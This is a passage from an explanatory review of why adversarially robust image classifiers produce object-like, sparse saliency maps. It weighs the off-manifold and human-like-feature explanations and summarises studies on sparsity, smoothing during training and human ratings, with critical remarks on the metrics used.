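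Researchers measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, an image-generating network whose gradients show how to change a picture to make it more probable. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. Penalising the gradient directly and training on noisy images gave the same pattern as adversarial training.

These results support the off-manifold explanation, but the measurements have limits. An autoencoder with only 128 numbers per image probably captures mostly coarse structure, so part of the result may come from losing high frequencies. The diffusion model's gradients describe what makes an image look natural, which may differ from what separates a cat from a dog. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity in deep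 networks.

### What the explanations predict

If robust networks give maps that look like the object because they use human-like features, they should also classify unusual images as people do. The off-manifold explanation predicts only that their gradients look natural. A network that recognises zebras by the surrounding grass could then have a clear, natural-looking map of the grass, and one that relies on a watermark could have a clean map of the watermark.

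Srinivas and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier has no gradient on a background unrelated to the class, because the background's contribution is the same for every class and cancels out. They also found that a robust network was relatively insensitive to noise on an irrelevant letter "A" placed beside a handwritten digit. But if zebras usually stand on grass, the grass contains information about the class, and even the best classifier can be sensitive to it.

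Zhang and Zhu describe a network trained to resist small spatial distortions instead of changes to individual pixel values. People ignore such distortions too, so under the human-like account this training should also give object-like maps. Yet the network's maps were much closer to those of an ordinary network. This supports a penalty on pixel gradients as the cause, although the result comes from only one kind of distortion.

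A test with people also counts against a strong version of the human-like account. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier favoured "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two classes. The four classifiers matched individual participants' choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time.

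The figures near 50% follow largely from the design, because exactly one of the two classifiers must match a participant's choice on each image, so their average has to be about 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues designed the images to divide similar networks, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise finds that even highly robust networks differ greatly from people in which images they assign to a class, though the most robust ones come closer for some classes.

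Both explanations can be partly right. Robust networks rely less on fine detail that people ignore, as the altered photographs show, but their maps can look right even if the networks and people do not fully agree on what makes an image a lion. A map that looks right is therefore evidence that the gradient follows natural variation in images. Showing that the classifier uses the correct feature still requires a test that changes that feature. Robust gradients do seem to be better at showing where useful information is, since they had clearly positive DiffROAR scores and did not highlight the uninformative block in BlockMNIST.

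### Sparse maps without a preference for outlines

Robust networks' maps may be sparse for a separate mathematical reason. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and a training goal closely related to adversarial training. They proved that, as the network and training set grow and the allowed perturbation shrinks, training approaches a classifier that has a low sum of absolute derivatives and low complexity among those with the highest possible accuracy.

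A small example shows why this favours sparse maps. Suppose a visual feature changes pixel a by 2 and pixel b by 1, and the score must rise by 6 when the feature appears:

| Gradient for (a, b) | Rise in score | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| (2.4, 1.2) | 6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

A limit on the change to each pixel value penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so it favours the first gradient. A limit on the overall size of the change, measured by its squared length, favours the second. The two classifiers respond identically to the feature, but pixel b is dark in the first map and visible in the second. Contours could dominate a robust network's map for the same reason, even if the whole surface helps to identify the object. Pixel values change most sharply at the contours.

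### Smoothing the network during training

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to make the saliency maps of robust networks more stable while keeping them sparse. They added a block near the start of the network that slightly blurs each activation map, mixes the blurred maps together and adds the result to the originals. They then used adversarial training as usual. This changes the classifier itself, unlike blurring a finished saliency map.

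They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels in a map have the same absolute value and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it. For stability, they used SSIM between the maps of an image before and after adding noise. They also used relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the worst case among slightly altered images with the same predicted class. Lower ROS is better. The table shows the results for raw gradients:

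| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
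| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, as measured by SSIM, more stable under noise. Smoothing improved this stability further. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability (ROS), and smoothing only partly reversed this, so the ordinary networks still had the best ROS. On Imagenette, adversarial training made the maps barely sparser and lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points, or 30 with smoothing.

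ROS may make robust networks' maps look less stable than they are. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, which is smaller in robust networks by design. If a map changes by 10% while the logits change by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, but if the logits change by only 0.1, it is 1. Sparse maps also contain many values near zero, where a negligible change can be large in relative terms. None of these measures compares networks trained from different seeds, so greater stability under noise doesn't mean that retraining would produce the same map.

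Bhusal and colleagues also showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network each map came from. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
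| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Some students described the adversarial maps as sharper but incomplete, and preferred the smoothed ones because they matched the object better. The study measured how convincing the maps looked, but not whether they helped anyone predict the network's behaviour. Its images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both robust networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on these datasets than the ordinary one, so the students placed more trust in the less accurate classifiers.
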